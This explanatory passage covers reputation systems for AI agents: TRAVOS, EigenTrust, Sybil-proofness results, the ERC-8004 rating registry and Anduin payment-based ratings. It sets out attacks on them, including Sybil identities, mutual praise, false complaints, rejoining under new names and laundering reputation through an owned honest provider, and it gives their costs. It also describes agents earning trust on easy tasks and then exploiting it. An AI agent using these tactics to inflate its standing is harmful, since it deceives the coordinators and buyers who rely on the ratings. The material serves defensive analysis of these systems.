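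In simulations with twenty witnesses, the liars reported the opposite of what they had seen, so a peer that was 90% reliable appeared to be 10% reliable. When half the witnesses lied, TRAVOS still did better than assuming every peer was 50% reliable, and it improved as it learned which witnesses to ignore. When all of them lied, it did worse than that assumption. Because learning took time, using reports temporarily gave worse estimates than the agent's own experience alone when there were ten past dealings per witness and half the witnesses lied. This did not happen with twenty past dealings per witness.

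An agent can test a witness only by dealing with peers that the witness has described, which is slow in a market where many pairs meet once. A witness can also report accurately until it can gain from lying, much as a peer can serve a coordinator honestly and then betray it. Strangers still have some influence, so a hundred invented witnesses, each reporting 18 of 20, would raise the estimate for an unknown peer from 0.5 to about 0.7.

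### Weighting raters by their own standing

EigenTrust weights each member's ratings by that member's own network-wide score, so agents don't need to test their own witnesses. Kamvar and colleagues assumed that members of a file-sharing network who supply genuine files also tend to rate others honestly.

For each pair of members, the system subtracts bad dealings from good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides by the rater's total, so that every rater has exactly one unit of trust to hand out. Let c_ij be the share that rater i gives to member j. In each round, member j's score becomes

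t_j ← (1 − a) Σ_i c_ij t_i + a p_j,

where p_j is member j's share of a fixed amount of trust reserved for *pre-trusted* members, such as the network's founders, and a is the weight on that reserve. The system repeats this until the scores settle.

Suppose A's good dealings outnumber its bad ones by six with B and by two with C, so A gives B 75% of its trust and C 25%. B gives A 75% and C 25%, and C splits its trust equally between A and B. With a = 0 and equal starting scores of 1/3, A's score after one round is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.42. With more rounds, the scores settle at 0.40 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.20 for C.

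Now two more members, X and Y, join and praise only each other:

| Situation | A | B | C | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y join, nobody is pre-trusted | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A is pre-trusted, a = 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but X does good work for C and gets a fifth of C's trust | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

In the first row, X and Y rank above C without having done any work for the others, because the trust they started with never leaves the pair. Pre-trusting A removes a fifth of the pair's trust every round, and nothing replaces it. But once C rewards X for some honest work, part of C's trust goes to X and circulates between X and Y. If nobody were pre-trusted, the pair would then eventually hold all the trust in the network.

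Even with A pre-trusted, Y gets a third of C's score without having served anyone outside the pair. Inventing Y also raises X's score from 0.026 to 0.065, a factor of two and a half. If X had no partner and rated nobody, EigenTrust would pass X's trust back to A.

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust against several kinds of attack. When malicious members acted independently, about 10% of downloads were fake, even in networks where malicious members were the majority. Most of those fakes came from honest members' mistakes, such as continuing to share a bad file they had downloaded. The researchers stress that the method depends on choosing pre-trusted members that belong to no malicious group.

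The scores can't replace a reliability estimate. They always add up to 1, so A's 0.40 doesn't mean A is right 40% of the time, and a coordinator can't use it to decide whether a check is worth its fee. Bad dealings also count the same as no dealings, since both give a share of zero.

### Four ways to corrupt reports

Attackers can combine these methods:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Why it can work |
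|---|---|---|
| Sybil attack | Creates many identities that report good dealings with it | Each identity counts as a separate witness |
| Mutual praise | Agrees with other members to exchange good ratings | The raters are separate parties and may have good records |
| False complaints | Reports failures by a rival | Others can't see what the rival delivered |
| Return under a new name | Drops an identity with a bad record and registers again | A blank record looks better than a bad one |

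A rule that weakens one attack may strengthen another. For example, EigenTrust counts negative totals as zero, so complaints have little effect, whether they are true or false. Limiting how much each identity can contribute reduces a single liar's influence but encourages the liar to create more identities.

### What rating formulas can't prevent

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A function is *symmetric* if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, so that renaming the members would change nothing. An attacker can exploit this by creating one fake identity for every member and having the fakes repeat all the ratings among themselves. Since the copy has the same pattern as the original network, the fake version of the top-rated member must get the same score as the real one, which gives the attacker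 a top-rated identity.

*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026), which proposed the coupling formula for borrowing evidence across skills, notes that the theorem covers scores in the style of PageRank, Google's early method for ranking web pages. Practical defences therefore try to limit the harm rather than eliminate it. The theorem doesn't imply that every attack takes little effort or that every rating is useless.

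Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof. Asymmetric functions treat particular members differently, for instance by calculating every score from the viewpoint of the agent that is asking. But asymmetry alone isn't enough. EigenTrust is asymmetric when A is pre-trusted, yet X still gained by inventing Y.

If newcomers are treated better than members with bad records, a member with a bad record can also benefit by rejoining under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in a game where many players with finite lives meet at random, can change their identities and occasionally make mistakes. They proved that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players.

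The dues have to grow with the gain from cheating. Suppose again that good standing earns a peer one unit of profit per task, with each later task worth 95% of the one before. If a new identity must do six tasks without profit, a cheater that takes one loses about 5 units, so the dues deter frauds that gain less than that. Deterring a fraud that gains 10 units takes fifteen such tasks. Every honest newcomer has to do them too, which is the social cost in the paper's title.

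Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to reduce it. An entry fee lets others trust newcomers sooner, but it keeps out those who expect to earn little. The other is to give each participant one free identity that it can't replace, which is possible with standard cryptography. Someone still has to make sure each participant gets only one. For AI agents, the participant would have to be the owner, since an owner can copy an agent at will.

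### A public registry of agent ratings

ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, is a standard for recording agents' identities and feedback about them on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner or operator, who can get around this rule with a new wallet, an account that holds an identity's funds.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. To find coordinated reviewers, they traced which wallet first funded each reviewer's wallet and grouped reviewers whose funds led back to the same source.

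| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three blockchains, removing the flagged ratings left 82% of rated agents with no ratings. A coordinator that filtered the registry this way could not use ratings to judge most of them.

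A shared source of funds isn't proof of fraud. One company may fund the wallets of many honest agents, and a currency exchange pays out to unrelated customers. The reviewers' behaviour strengthens the case for fraud, at least for the largest groups, which rated long lists of agents with the same few scores and labels. But among agents that still had feedback once the flagged ratings were removed, those ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of this may be automated rating by a single service rather than an attempt to promote particular agents.

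The remaining ratings have problems too. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that agents commonly use there. The registry also sets no common scale. Under the label "review", some Ethereum users rated out of 5 and others out of 100, so a plain average counts 4 out of 5 the same as 4 out of 100.

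Manipulating that average costs almost nothing. On each blockchain, one extra rating of 100 was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90, which cost $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum. False complaints are just as easy, because the registry accepts very large negative numbers. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

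ERC-8004's designers warn about Sybil attacks and expect users or separate services to select trustworthy reviewers rather than rely on the plain average. Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-rating services the designers envisioned don't yet exist. They recommend using medians, capping each reviewer's influence, grouping reviewers by source of funds, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. They didn't measure whether false ratings had caused anyone to lose money. Many of the rated agents may not have been in use, since only 3–15% of registered agents had a valid description that listed a service.

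### Ratings from payments

*Anduin* replaces ratings with payments, which are harder to fake when they go to an honest provider, because the attacker loses the money. An attacker can still pay itself as often as it likes, since the money comes back.

Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million payments, totaling $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026 through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments. The median payment was one cent. To rate a provider for a particular buyer, Anduin finds other buyers that pay the providers this buyer already pays, and looks at where else they spend money.

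The rating is a *maximum flow*. Each payment acts as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid, and the rating is the most that can flow from the buyer to the new provider. The paper gives a small example, here with names added:

1. The coordinator has paid B $4.
2. Buyer K has paid B $8 and a new provider, N, $8.
3. Buyer L has paid B $1 and N $1.

K and L could together carry $9 from B to N, but only $4 can leave the coordinator, so N's rating is 4. Many providers reach that limit and tie. In the version that performed best, Anduin multiplies the coordinator's $4 by the number of buyers that link B to N. Here there are two, K and L, so the capacity rises to $8 and N's rating to 8.

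Suppose an attacker creates a thousand fake buyers that pay the attacker's provider $1,000 each. These payments don't count until the fakes also pay B, because every route from the coordinator passes through B. To get the provider a rating of 8, the fakes must pay B at least $8 in total, however many there are.

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 813 buyers that went on to pay an established provider for the first time. The table shows how often each method ranked that provider first, and the estimated cost of putting an attacker's provider at the top of the list:

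| Method | Ranked the next provider first | Cost to top all 813 lists | Cost to top the biggest buyer's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of a provider's buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | not given |
| Count buyers that share a provider with this buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $1.86 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $289 |
| Maximum flow, multiplied version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $291 |

The $8,259 is 20% of the 813 buyers' total spending and 23 times the cost of defeating the second method. The two methods predicted about equally well, so Anduin's advantage is its resistance to manipulation. That protection is much weaker when an attacker targets a single buyer. Reaching the top of the biggest buyer's list costs only 2.3% of that buyer's spending. Getting into the top five on all 813 lists costs $1,661, which may be enough for an attacker if buyers try several providers.

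The real cost could be lower still, because the attacker gets services for its money and may be able to use or resell them. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers that the buyer already pays. An attacker that runs one honest, useful service could have its fake buyers pay that service, recover the money, and pass the reputation on to a second provider. This is similar to an agent earning trust with an easy skill and using it to be trusted with a hard one.

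Payment is also weak evidence of quality. A buyer that pays once and is disappointed leaves the same record as one that is satisfied but needs nothing more. Repeated payments are better evidence, but they may only show that a service is cheap or that nobody has checked its work. The test measured whether Anduin could predict buyers' next choices, not whether those choices were good. It also covered few buyers, because only 3,656 of the 136,646 in the 90-day record paid anyone in the following 30 days. A buyer with no payments gets no ratings, and a new provider has no rating until a linked buyer pays it.

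The researchers did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments. Circle benefits if agents make more payments in USDC and if the payment record becomes a standard source of trust. An independent test would therefore be useful, particularly of the attack costs, which come from simulated attackers.

### When to pool reports

Sharing reports helps most when each agent has little experience with a peer. Suppose ten coordinators have each given the same peer two tasks, and it got 16 of the 20 right. Each coordinator's own estimate of the peer's success rate has a standard deviation of about 0.2, and pooling their results reduces this to 0.09. Sharing also helps honest newcomers, because they don't have to prove themselves to each coordinator separately.

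The same pool can also let one false report mislead every coordinator. Suppose a peer fails most of the time. Nine coordinators together report 5 successes in 18 tasks, but a tenth is corrupt and reports 100 successes. The pooled estimate is then 106/120, or 0.88, and all ten coordinators start to rely on the peer.

Limiting each source to two outcomes lowers the estimate to 8/22, or 0.36. But the limit has to apply to each owner, not each identity, or the corrupt coordinator will report under fifty names. A company that owns all its coordinators can easily enforce this. In an open market, a coordinator could accept reports only from parties it has dealt with or whose ownership someone has verified, but it would then have fewer reports.

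Some shared evidence can be used without trusting the reporter. Xia and Wang point out that once a program has verified an outcome, it doesn't matter who passes the record on, although a dishonest party can still withhold unfavourable results. Sharing the task, the answer and the test is better than sharing a score, because the recipient can rerun the test. Where only opinions are available, the coordinator can use them to set its starting estimate of a newcomer, giving them the weight of a few outcomes, and can still check the newcomer's first tasks. The coordinator should also record who made each report, so that it can remove all of a source's reports if that source turns out to be corrupt.
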